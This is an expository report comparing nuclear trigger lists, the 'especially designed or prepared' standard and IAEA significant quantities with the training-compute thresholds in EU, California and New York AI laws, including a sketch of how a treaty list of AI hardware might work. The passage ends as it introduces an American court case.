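# Nuclear trigger lists and IAEA significant quantities as models for a treaty compute trigger

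## What nuclear controls and compute thresholds define

Governments have used trigger lists and significant quantities to control civil nuclear activity since the 1970s. A trigger list names equipment and materials that a supplier country exports only if the nuclear material involved comes under international inspection. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, plans its inspections around that amount. Legislators have since written comparable rules for artificial intelligence, called compute triggers, which set the amount of computing at which an AI model's developer takes on legal duties. The European Union, California and New York have each enacted one. No treaty in force contains one, though researchers have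 drafted treaties that would.

### Why inspectors count material

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, whose atoms split when struck by a neutron and release more neutrons that split more atoms. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 matter most for weapons. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, today mostly by spinning uranium gas in chains of centrifuges. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapon designers have favoured about 90 percent. The same type of centrifuge can produce both.

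Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors make it when uranium-238 in their fuel absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant can then separate it chemically from the spent fuel. The legal texts call natural uranium and thorium "source material", and they call plutonium, enriched uranium and the rarer uranium-233 "special fissionable material".

The IAEA's safeguards are its accounting, inspection and monitoring measures. Article III.A.5 of the agency's founding Statute, quoted in its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), authorises safeguards over materials, services, equipment, facilities and "information" that the agency supplies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) set a narrower scope, covering source and special fissionable material.

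Design knowledge would have been a poor basis for nuclear controls. In the mid-1960s, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which a few young physicists with no weapons experience tried to design a bomb from public literature. Within about three years they had a credible design. Fissile material, by contrast, comes out of large and expensive plants, and an operator can weigh it, sample it and measure its radiation. Removing material also leaves a shortfall in the inventory, whereas someone can copy a drawing and leave the original in place. Policing knowledge also faced a political obstacle, because Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its parties the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses.

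### The treaty and the three bodies around it

Under Article III.1 of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose official text the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) publishes, each non-nuclear-weapon state accepts IAEA safeguards on all source or special fissionable material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. This duty covers activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control. The stated purpose is to prevent diversion from peaceful uses to weapons or other nuclear explosives. Article IX.3 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Article III.1 does not bind the five parties that meet this definition: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

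Article III.2 bars every party from providing source or special fissionable material to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless that material comes under safeguards. The same condition applies to equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material. When a party supplies such equipment, the safeguards apply to the uranium or plutonium that goes through it.

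The treaty contains no kilogram figure or equipment list. Officials supplied both later, in documents that are much easier to change than a treaty.

The IAEA concludes a safeguards agreement with each state, receives that state's accounts of its nuclear material and sends inspectors to verify them. Two groups of supplier governments coordinate exports, which the IAEA does not license. The first, the Zangger Committee, formed after the treaty came into force and describes itself as the "faithful interpreter" of Article III.2. It has 39 members, including all five nuclear-weapon states, and maintains a trigger list whose entries it calls illustrative examples of "especially designed or prepared" goods.

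The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. Part 1 of its guidelines covers nuclear material, equipment and technology. Part 2 covers dual-use items, which have ordinary civil uses but could also make a major contribution to a weapons programme. Article III.2 does not mention dual-use goods, so Part 2 rests on an agreement among suppliers rather than on the treaty. Supplier governments wrote the lists of both the Zangger Committee (INFCIRC/209) and the NSG (INFCIRC/254), but the IAEA publishes them as information circulars. National authorities put the lists into domestic law and approve or refuse each export.

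### Six ways to define a controlled thing

Complete gas centrifuges that a company wants to export for an enrichment plant in another country are easy to classify, because the trigger lists name them. The supplier's government refuses the export of a named item unless safeguards will apply in the recipient state.

Other parts of the order, such as valves and pumps, could be used in a centrifuge plant or a dairy. They are controlled if they are "especially designed or prepared" for the plant. This standard depends on what the maker designed the part for, which an official may have to work out from drawings and specifications. A part that meets it faces the same condition of supply as the centrifuge.

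The company also wants to ship high-strength aluminium, which aircraft makers buy as well. Nobody designed the metal for enrichment, so a design standard would not cover it. The NSG's dual-use list instead sets cut-offs for measurable properties such as strength or accuracy, which it calls control parameters. An alloy beyond the stated value needs an export licence. An official then weighs the application and may well approve it.

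If the alloy falls just short of the cut-off, the exporter may still need a licence. Catch-all controls require one for an unlisted item when the end use or end user is of concern, for example when the buyer works for a weapons programme.

Once the plant is running, the IAEA has uranium to count and uses two further definitions. The significant quantity is a mass of material, set at 8 kilograms for plutonium and at other values for uranium. Inspectors use it to determine how large a loss they need to be able to detect, and so how much checking a plant requires. The state's obligation does not depend on reaching this amount, since Article III.1 already covers all the material. The effective kilogram is a weighted unit that puts material of different types and enrichments on one scale, where a kilogram of plutonium counts for far more than a kilogram of reactor fuel. Safeguards agreements use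 it to set how often inspectors may visit a facility and which shipments a state has to announce in advance.

A trigger can lead to a report, an inspection, a licence application or a refusal, and drafters choose that consequence separately from the form of the definition. A definition that triggers refusals has to be more precise than one that triggers reports, because a mistaken refusal can hold up a power station rather than just create some paperwork.

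### Training compute and why lawmakers chose it

Developers train a large AI model by running a program over a large amount of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, a little at each step. These adjustments require arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training, whereas a chip's speed is the number it performs per second.

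The European threshold is 10^25 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about 12 days, and about 116 days to reach the American threshold of 10^26. Real training runs take two or three times longer because the chips run well below full speed. Engineers can also estimate the total from the model's design, using a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token of training data (a token is a word or part of one). By this estimate, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens requires 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the European threshold.

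Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. A recital to the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, describes it as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, presents 10^25 floating-point operations as an initial threshold meant to capture the most advanced models.

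California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a yearly review of its definitions. Reviewers must consider whether a developer can determine before training if the law will cover it, how simple that determination is, and whether an outsider could verify it. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria because a company has to budget for its chips before it starts. It does less well on the third because the developer and its data-centre supplier hold most of the records. The legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a high compute threshold spares them without anyone having to test their models.

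The laws do not all count the same operations. The European recital counts computing for activities meant to improve the model before release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that a model produces). California and New York count the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, but do not mention synthetic data. They also count integer operations, while the European article refers only to floating-point ones. The same model could therefore have a different total under the European rules than under the state laws, even if everyone agreed on the measurements.

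### Compute triggers in law at the end of 2026

The European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, still has the 10^25 compute threshold after that month's amendments to the AI Act. New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) on December 19, 2025, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A replacement text followed in 2026, which the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets out in full. The act starts to apply on January 1, 2027.

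| Law | Compute trigger | Obligation | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities, which puts it in the "systemic risk" class; the provider must evaluate the model, mitigate risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Transparency report when releasing a model; critical safety incidents reported within 15 days; for developers with revenue above $500 million, a public safety framework and regular summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 1, 2026 |
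| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Largely as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; developers above $500 million must also file a disclosure statement | Enacted; applies from January 1, 2027 |

The list of European duties comes from a compliance guide titled *EU AI Act*; the official article does not list them. California's start date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

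All three figures are quantities, like the significant quantity, but unlike it they determine whether any duties apply. A state must accept safeguards on its plutonium whether it holds 8 kilograms or 2. An American developer whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, while one that goes past 10^26 takes on all the duties for its class. In that respect, the compute trigger works more like a trigger list, where an item is either listed or not.

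Crossing the threshold has lighter consequences than a trigger list does, though, because a developer needs no permission to train and no inspector has to visit. New York comes nearest to requiring a licence, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers identity, addresses, ownership and contacts, and the act does not require an official to judge the model safe before the developer can file. Failure to file costs $1,000 a day. Failure to publish its framework or report an incident can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations.

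The laws also use tests other than compute. The two American laws apply only to a "foundation model", which must have broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks, so they exclude a weather simulation of any size. New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities. In Europe, reaching the compute figure creates a presumption, but the Commission can also designate a model that never reached it. The criteria, set out in the annex reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the kinds of input and output, and training compute. Like a catch-all control, this power reaches below the cut-off, but its use depends on the model and its impact rather than on the customer.

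New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, that starts in early 2027 and adds independent audits, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). South Korea began enforcing its own act in January 2026. Its safety duties depend on technical thresholds, including cumulative training compute. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria at that point. The government also planned a grace period of at least a year without investigations or sanctions.

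The United States has no federal equivalent. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced on July 23, 2026, would cover only developers training models above 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California and New York. Its original wording would have barred states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors proposed letting more protective state laws stay in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but the full text of that version had not appeared by the end of the month.

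## How the nuclear trigger lists name controlled items

### Two memoranda and ten letters

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared", the phrase Article III.2 uses to identify equipment whose export requires safeguards. A company bidding to supply pumps for a foreign reactor could not tell whether the sale was covered, and a government that read the phrase leniently could help its own firms win orders over firms from stricter countries. Between 1971 and 1974, 15 states that sold nuclear goods, or might soon do so, met informally in Vienna to agree on one reading, with Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, as chair. Some of them had not yet joined the treaty. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, the states wanted to base the definition and their export procedures on "fair commercial competition".

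In 1972 the Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear supplier states, reached consensus on two memoranda. Memorandum A covers source and special fissionable material. Memorandum B covers equipment, along with non-nuclear materials that some reactors need, such as heavy water and graphite, and an annex clarifies its entries. The two memoranda became known as the trigger list because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards.

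The group had decided that its decisions would not bind its members, so there was nothing to ratify. Instead, each government declared to the others, in an exchange of notes, that it would apply the memoranda through its own export law. Most of them also sent identically worded letters to the IAEA's Director General, asking him to inform the agency's other members. On 3 September 1974 the agency published the letters of ten governments, all dated 22 August, as INFCIRC/209, the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974). The senders included the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. West Germany and the Netherlands, which became parties to the treaty only in 1975, left out the reference to Article III.2 but attached the same memoranda. Other governments joined by sending their own letters, and the index to the IAEA's *Communications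 Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* lists two more by October.

An exporter must therefore follow national law, which can differ between countries. Each government kept discretion over how to interpret the list and the right to require safeguards on goods not on it. The American representative noted in a separate letter that the United States already required them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit group, says in its profile *Zangger Committee (ZAC)* that the committee has no formal means of enforcing compliance. The committee's members do exchange confidential reports each April on their exports and licences to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty.

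### The conditions of supply

A supplier that follows the memoranda attaches three conditions to a sale. The buyer's government must promise not to divert the nuclear material involved to weapons or other nuclear explosives. It must have an agreement with the IAEA that puts this material under safeguards. It may re-export what it bought to another non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty only if that state also accepts safeguards.

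These conditions apply to sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty, because non-nuclear-weapon states that are party to it already accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. When an outside state buys a reactor vessel, inspectors check the uranium and plutonium in the reactor that uses it, but they have no right to enter a second reactor that the state built without listed imports. Treaty parties are relevant mainly as possible re-exporters, and the Zangger Committee (2015) expects them to use the list when deciding on their own sales.

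The suppliers listed the steel reactor vessel, though it contains no uranium when it leaves the factory, because its sale is visible and comes years before the reactor makes any plutonium. That leaves time to get a safeguards agreement in place.

### India's test and the London guidelines

India, which had stayed outside the treaty, exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, three months before the letters reached the IAEA. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that was not under IAEA safeguards. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. India had promised both countries to use their goods peacefully, and it called the explosion peaceful. India had built its own plant to separate the plutonium, a step that an export list limited to hardware could easily fail to cover.

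Suppliers responded by meeting in London, this time with France, which did not join the treaty until 1992. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) convened in February 1975 and had 15 members when it completed its guidelines in September 1977, according to a Cambridge University Press summary, *Guidelines for nuclear transfers, the Nuclear Suppliers' Group* (2010). Using the same legal form as the Vienna group, each member sent the IAEA a letter on 11 January 1978. The IAEA published the letters the next month as INFCIRC/254, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978).

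The new trigger list copied most of the Zangger entries and added plants for making heavy water. The 1974 annex referred only to "each of the major items" of enrichment equipment, while the 1978 annex named seven, including gas centrifuge assemblies and gaseous diffusion barriers. The guidelines also applied to sales to every non-nuclear-weapon state, including treaty parties. Buyers had to guard the material and facilities, and they needed the supplier's consent before passing on heavy water, weapons-usable material or a sensitive plant. Suppliers agreed to use "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

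The guidelines covered technology as well as hardware. They defined technology as unpublished technical data, in physical form, for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants. Because it is hard to trace what a buyer does with a set of drawings, the suppliers agreed to presume copying in some cases. If a state imported a centrifuge plant and then built another of the same type, which started up within an agreed period of at least 20 years after the first, the suppliers would treat the second plant as a product of the imported technology without proof of copying, and it would need safeguards. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland told the IAEA on the day they accepted the guidelines that they could not yet fully apply the technology rules because they lacked the necessary laws.

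The members disagreed about how much of a buyer's nuclear programme the safeguards should cover. In 1977 Britain and the Soviet Union proposed that they cover the whole fuel cycle, and most delegations except the French supported this, according to NonPro Archive's *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023), a summary of a British government file. NonPro Archive's *Pages 27-30 from FCO 66912* (2023), another summary from that file, records that Canada wanted to make the guidelines binding and change "should" to "shall". The 1978 text included neither proposal. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland each sent an extra letter in favour of covering the whole fuel cycle.

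The NSG later required non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material before buying anything on the list. This condition applies to supply agreements made after 3 April 1992 and appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), a later edition of the guidelines. Suppliers may make an exception when an existing facility needs the item to operate safely, and in 2008 they also exempted India.

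### Commercial competition and the cartel charge

A supplier willing to sell without inspections has an advantage over its rivals. All 15 governments acknowledged in their 1978 letters that suppliers should stop competing for sales through their safeguards and non-proliferation terms. Ending that competition requires every major supplier to take part, and in 1974 France had not. Memorandum A addressed France's absence indirectly, by requiring suppliers to obtain assurances before selling nuclear material to a nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty, which then meant France or China, that the material would not go on to an unsafeguarded buyer. By 1994 France was sending the IAEA the same kind of letter as the other suppliers.

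Many buyers saw the London group as a cartel. Developing countries objected that Article IV of the treaty promised them access to these goods, yet the sellers had met in secret to set the terms, and treaty parties now faced conditions they had never negotiated. Italy, itself a supplier, declared in its 1978 letter that the guidelines could not limit its rights under Article IV. The treaty's review conferences raised the complaint more mildly. A working group in 1995 called for consultations among all interested states, and the 2000 conference asked that any supplier arrangement be transparent.

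The suppliers answered that common terms keep safeguards out of the bargaining over a sale and still allow peaceful trade. The 2011 guidelines require the special rules on enrichment exports to be consistent with Article IV. The Zangger Committee began an outreach programme in 2001. Any treaty party that can supply listed goods and is prepared to apply the rules may seek membership, but the committee's meetings are still confidential.

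The charge that nuclear suppliers act as a cartel applies more to their policy of restraint than to the three conditions of supply, because a state can accept every inspection the IAEA asks for and still find nobody willing to sell it an enrichment plant. The charge has little force against the conditions themselves, which set no prices or quotas and let a buyer who accepts inspection go ahead with the purchase.

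### How an entry works

A trigger-list entry names an item and usually adds a condition about its purpose, purity or size. Some entries also set a minimum quantity, below which suppliers regard an export as insignificant, and a period over which they add shipments together. Four entries show how these parts have changed across three editions of the Zangger list, all published by the IAEA: Rev.1, *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1990); Rev.4, *Communication of 24 January 2017 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2017); and Rev.6, *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025).

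| Item | Condition | Rev.1 (1990) | Rev.4 (2017) | Rev.6 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | Can sustain a controlled fission chain reaction | Excludes reactors designed to make no more than 100 g of plutonium a year | No exclusion by size | As in 2017 |
| Heavy water and other deuterium compounds | More than 1 deuterium atom per 5,000 hydrogen atoms; for reactor use | Over 200 kg of deuterium per recipient country in any 12 months | Over 200 kg per recipient country in a calendar year | Same floor; exporting government determines whether the use is in a reactor |
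| Nuclear-grade graphite | Impurities below 5 parts per million boron equivalent; density above 1.50 g/cm³ | Over 30 tonnes per recipient country in any 12 months | Over 1 kg, no period; for reactor use only | As in 2017 |
| Zirconium tubes | Especially designed or prepared for a reactor | Over 500 kg in any 12 months; less than 1 part hafnium to 500 of zirconium | Over 10 kg, no period; fuel cladding only; hafnium ratio merely "typically" below 1:500 | As in 2017 |

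The reactor entry originally excluded very small "zero energy" reactors, which researchers use for experiments at almost no power. At 100 grams of plutonium a year, such a reactor would need 80 years to produce 8 kilograms, the IAEA's significant quantity. Suppliers could not rely on the design figure alone, because under a note to the entry a reactor lost the exclusion if someone could reasonably modify it to make significantly more plutonium, or if its designers meant it to run for long periods at significant power. By 2017 the committee had dropped the exclusion, so the entry now covers fission reactors of every size. The list includes no explanation for the change.

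A reactor has thousands of parts, so the annex specifies which ones count as part of "a reactor". These are the items inside or directly attached to the vessel, the equipment that controls the power level, and the components that hold or control the primary coolant (the fluid that carries heat out of the core). Exporting the complete set of major items covered by this definition counts as exporting a reactor, even if they are shipped separately. The annex also lists individual parts in their own entries, six in 1990 and ten in 2017.

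Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen that slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them. A reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium and produce plutonium without an enrichment plant. Ordinary water has about one deuterium atom for every 6,400 of hydrogen, so the 1:5,000 condition excludes ordinary water and very little else. The 200 kg floor counts only the deuterium, so a supplier cannot get below it by diluting the product. About a tonne of heavy water contains that much deuterium. CIRUS needed about 20 tonnes, so a state that bought just under the floor from one supplier every year would take about 20 years to fill a similar reactor. Because each government applies the floor to its own exports, a state with five suppliers would take about four years.

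The change from any 12 months to a calendar year weakened the heavy-water floor. Under the 1990 wording, a supplier that shipped 200 kilograms of deuterium in December and another 200 in January had exceeded the floor. Under the current wording, the shipments fall in different years, so neither year's total exceeds it. The committee may have chosen a calendar year because it is easier for a licensing office to administer, but the list contains no explanation.

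In her letter explaining the 2025 changes, the committee's chair describes the new note on deuterium and heavy water as a clarification that controls apply only to exports for reactor use. The entry already contained the words "for use in a nuclear reactor", and the note adds that the exporting government determines whether an export is for that use. The committee also added three production processes to the section on heavy-water plants. It removed infrared absorption analysers because those used in these plants are not especially designed or prepared for making heavy water.

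Graphite also slows neutrons, but it must be very pure because traces of boron and some other elements absorb them. The entry expresses each impurity as the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons. By 2017 it included the formula, which multiplies the impurity's concentration by (σZ × AB) / (σB × AZ), where σ measures how readily an element (Z) or boron (B) captures slow neutrons and A is its atomic mass. One part per million of cadmium, for example, counts as about 0.3 parts per million of boron. Adding the results gives a single purity figure for the graphite.

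The threshold for controlling graphite exports fell from 30 tonnes to 1 kilogram. In the 1990s suppliers wrote to the IAEA to replace the graphite entry, citing developments in nuclear technology in general terms. The United States suggested another amendment in 2003, according to NTI. Neither source explains so large a cut, but a change in the entry's wording may. The 1990 entry covered pure graphite whatever its use, and only the high threshold kept ordinary industrial orders out. Once the entry applied only to graphite for reactors, the threshold could be very low. However, an official now has to find out what the buyer intends to do with the graphite.

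Zirconium tubes hold reactor fuel, and each fuel assembly in a large power reactor contains roughly 100 kilograms of the metal. The 1974 entry set a floor of 500 kilograms but no time period, so a supplier could have stayed below it by splitting an order. The NSG's 1978 list applied the 500-kilogram floor to annual totals. The current floor of 10 kilograms is less than one assembly needs, but it again has no time period, so the entry doesn't cover a series of 9-kilogram shipments. A government would have to use its general discretion to stop them.

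Conditions based on a design feature can also become outdated. Reprocessing plants dissolve spent fuel in acid, and the list used to name "critically safe tanks", which have a narrow shape that prevents an accidental chain reaction, for this step. By 2025 the committee had replaced the phrase with dissolver vessels in general. According to an explanatory note, an operator can safely use a tank of another shape by processing small batches.

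The thresholds for nuclear material in Memorandum A have not changed since 1974. A supplier may disregard yearly exports to one country below 500 kilograms of natural uranium, 1,000 kilograms of depleted uranium or 1,000 kilograms of thorium. For special fissionable material the threshold is 50 effective grams (thousandths of an effective kilogram), which for plutonium means 50 grams. Suppliers also disregard tiny amounts in measuring instruments and uranium that will be used to make alloys or ceramics.

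### What a list of AI hardware would need

An AI list would first need an obligation that exporting a listed item would trigger. Nuclear suppliers could demand safeguards because the IAEA already had inspectors and standard agreements. Chip suppliers could require a recipient state to declare the data centre where the chips will go and to let inspectors verify large training runs there. The chips would then be traceable goods whose export leads to inspections, as reactor vessels are on the nuclear lists.

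The entry for a data centre would need to define what counts as part of the facility, as the entry for a reactor does. It might include the AI chips, their servers and the fast network that lets the chips work together on one model. Exporting the whole set would count as exporting the facility, even if the parts came from several factories. Drafters could exclude small sites with a note like the one on zero-energy reactors. Under such a note, a building with 500 chips but enough power and cooling for 50,000 would count as a 50,000-chip site, because it could easily expand to that size.

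Quantity floors matter more for chips than for reactors, because one chip cannot train a frontier model and suppliers sell chips in very large numbers. Drafters would need a common unit for different chips, just as boron equivalent is a common unit for different impurities. One candidate is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a set of chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing performance. If a floor of 1,000 H100-equivalents per recipient, a figure chosen only for illustration, applied to each shipment, a buyer could order 900 at a time indefinitely. If it applied to each calendar year, the buyer could take 900 in December and 900 in January. Applying the floor to a rolling 12-month total would catch both patterns.

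A rolling total still fails if each supplier counts only its own sales. Five suppliers could each ship 900 chips to the same buyer in a year, 4,500 in total, without any of them reaching the floor. Governments would have to combine their sales records faster than a confidential report each April allows. They would also need to count what the buyer already has, since a buyer that stays at 900 a year owns 4,500 after five years. A buyer could accumulate heavy water in the same way, but the yearly floor for heavy water is a small fraction of what a reactor needs. A chip floor would have to be similarly small compared with the number of chips in a large training run.

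Drafters would then have to decide who counts as the recipient. The heavy-water floor applies to a whole country, which suits a material that few organisations buy. Thousands of companies buy AI chips, so a national floor would catch almost every order to a large economy. Buyers could avoid a floor for each company by splitting orders among subsidiaries, unless suppliers added together the orders of all firms under common control.

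Nuclear suppliers have not fully settled who counts as the end user either. British guidance from 2020 refers to cases where the UK and other governments interpreted the term differently, and it identifies fuel sent to a fabricator as the problem area, according to WorldECR's *‘Legitimate differences’ fuel nuclear end-use confusion* (2020). AI chips can pass from a server assembler to a data-centre owner, who then rents them to a developer in another country, so the developer gets the computing without importing anything.

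The largest gap in a trigger list is that it applies only to exports. Many of the leading AI developers are in the United States and can train on chips that never leave the country. A state that makes its own chips would also escape an export list. A treaty list would therefore have to apply when an operator installs the hardware, wherever that is, as well as when a supplier ships it abroad. That would also weaken any accusation that the suppliers are acting as a cartel, because they would be accepting the same inspections they asked of their customers.

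## The "especially designed or prepared" standard

### A phrase defined by examples

Most equipment on the trigger lists is there because it was "especially designed or prepared" (EDP) for nuclear work. The treaty does not define the phrase, so the Zangger Committee listed examples instead of writing a general test. There is still no concise definition, according to the US Department of Energy's *Especially Designed or Prepared (EDP)*, a guide for people who manage sensitive equipment.

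The guide treats "designed" and "prepared" as alternatives. An item qualifies if someone made it to order, adapted it or modified it so that it can process, use or produce special fissionable material. Equipment that performs a function described in the trigger list may qualify even if no entry names it, partly because governments keep some items off the published list for secrecy.

The list covers an item especially designed for a nuclear site only if the item plays a part in making or using fissionable material. In the guide's example, a trash can shaped to fit an awkward corner of a reactor building is not covered. An official therefore has to establish what an item was designed to do as well as where it will go.

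### Three readings and the evidence for them

On the narrowest reading, "especially designed or prepared" covers only items with no use outside the nuclear industry. A broader reading includes items whose designers had nuclear use in mind along with other uses. The word "prepared" also covers ordinary products altered for nuclear work. A licensing officer needs different evidence to apply each reading.

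| Reading | Example | Useful evidence | How an exporter can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed only for nuclear use | Remote-controlled machine for cutting up spent fuel | Drawings; lack of any other customers | Find a second use for the product |
| Designed with nuclear use among its purposes | Pump designed for both nuclear and chemical plants | Design instructions, test plans, unexplained spare capacity | Keep nuclear use out of the design records |
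| Ordinary product modified for nuclear use | Catalogue valve refitted for an enrichment plant | Purchase order, customer's specification, comparison with the standard model | Ship the standard model and let the buyer modify it |

The Department of Energy goes further than any of these. Its guide treats an unmodified catalogue item as potentially EDP if it meets a customer's specifications for a particular nuclear application. The vendor sells the same item to non-nuclear customers, such as dairies, so the evidence that it is EDP is in the customer's order.

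The size of an order can also be an important sign of end use, as the IAEA's 2017 edition of the Zangger list notes. The parts of a gas centrifuge that do not rotate are fairly easy to make and need no unusual materials, but an enrichment plant needs a great many of them.

### Valves and pumps

Centrifuges enrich uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive gas. The 2017 list names materials that resist it, including stainless steel, aluminium, copper and nickel alloys. Makers of ordinary industrial valves use all of these, so a stainless-steel valve is not EDP just because it resists the gas. The Department of Energy's example of an EDP valve is a standard valve modified to fit an enrichment plant and useful for nothing else afterward. If the buyer makes the modification after delivery, the valve was not EDP when it crossed the border. An officer could have stopped it only under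 catch-all controls, which depend on learning what the buyer plans to do.

A manufacturer may sell the same pump model to both nuclear and coal-fired power stations. The trigger list covers pumps especially designed or prepared to circulate a reactor's primary coolant. It describes typical features, such as elaborate seals to prevent leaks, and includes pumps certified to the top class of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' nuclear code. A general-purpose pump for the steam side of the station is not covered, even if a nuclear operator buys it.

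Equipment certified to the nuclear code carries a mark called the N stamp, which the Department of Energy's guide treats as proof of EDP status. That seems too strong, because the trigger list excludes heat exchangers for a reactor's emergency cooling system, which a manufacturer can build to the same code. The stamp is good evidence that a part will go into a nuclear plant, but an officer still has to check what the part does there.

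Some products match the physical descriptions on both the trigger list and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list. The trigger list covers bellows-sealed valves with an inside diameter of 10 to 160 millimetres, made of resistant materials, if they are especially designed or prepared for a centrifuge plant. The dual-use list covers bellows-sealed valves of 5 millimetres or more made of aluminium, nickel or nickel-rich alloys. A 20-millimetre nickel valve fits both descriptions, so its classification depends on its purpose. The exporter has a reason to call it an ordinary industrial valve, because a dual-use item needs only a licence. In the United States, the classification also determines which agency handles the export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2008), the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, left valves specially designed or prepared for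 certain nuclear uses to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

For some enrichment equipment, the suppliers' controls no longer depend on the buyer's purpose. A gas centrifuge can separate uranium or stable isotopes, which are non-radioactive forms of elements used in medicine and research, and the 2017 list controls centrifuge equipment for either use. The same rule covers gaseous diffusion and two other processes, but governments are to judge laser and chemical methods case by case, since their relevance to uranium depends on the element the buyer wants to separate.

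### How description took over from purpose

Early disputes were about which items the trigger list named. In the late 1970s, Swiss companies supplied valves and gas-handling equipment to Pakistan's enrichment programme. The United States protested, but Swiss officials held that the list covered complete centrifuge units and not these items. The Zangger Committee added detail on centrifuge enrichment in 1984 and text on valves for centrifuge plants in 2008, according to a paper its members submitted to the 2026 treaty review conference. The committee attributes the 1984 change to technological developments and does not mention Pakistan.

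Trigger list entries now combine a purpose with measurable thresholds. Frequency changers, which supply the alternating current that drives centrifuge motors, are covered only if they are especially designed or prepared for that job, deliver at least 600 hertz, and hold the frequency to better than 0.2 percent. An exporter can test a product against the two figures without guessing how an official will interpret a phrase, and officials in different countries are more likely to reach the same answer.

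The figures also narrow the entry. A frequency changer built for centrifuges but limited to 590 hertz does not meet it, even if its purpose is clear. Governments can still control it because they kept discretion over unlisted items, but a company can reasonably object that the published entry excludes it. Elsewhere the drafters made the limits less strict by putting words such as "typically" and "usually" before a measurement.

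Samuel Evans describes this trade-off in *Revising export control lists* (2014). Lists with objective criteria are easier for exporters to use and can be limited to the goods that cause concern, but governments must keep updating them. Lists based on design intent need less updating but more officials to interpret them. A detailed enough entry is also a security risk because it can serve as a blueprint. According to Evans, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has a handbook to help officials match products to entries but has not published it, perhaps because some ambiguity in the public text is useful.

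Broad readings also burden buyers. According to a 2005 Zangger Committee paper, a committee at the 1990 treaty review conference agreed on text asking the Zangger Committee to ensure that its requirements did not hamper purchases for peaceful nuclear energy. The conference adopted no final document.

### "Specially designed" in an American court

Supplier groups meet in private, so their arguments over wording rarely become public. A US criminal case about a closely related phrase, "specially designed", made one such argument public. The appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Lachman* (Dyk, 2004) sets out the facts, taking the contested evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution.

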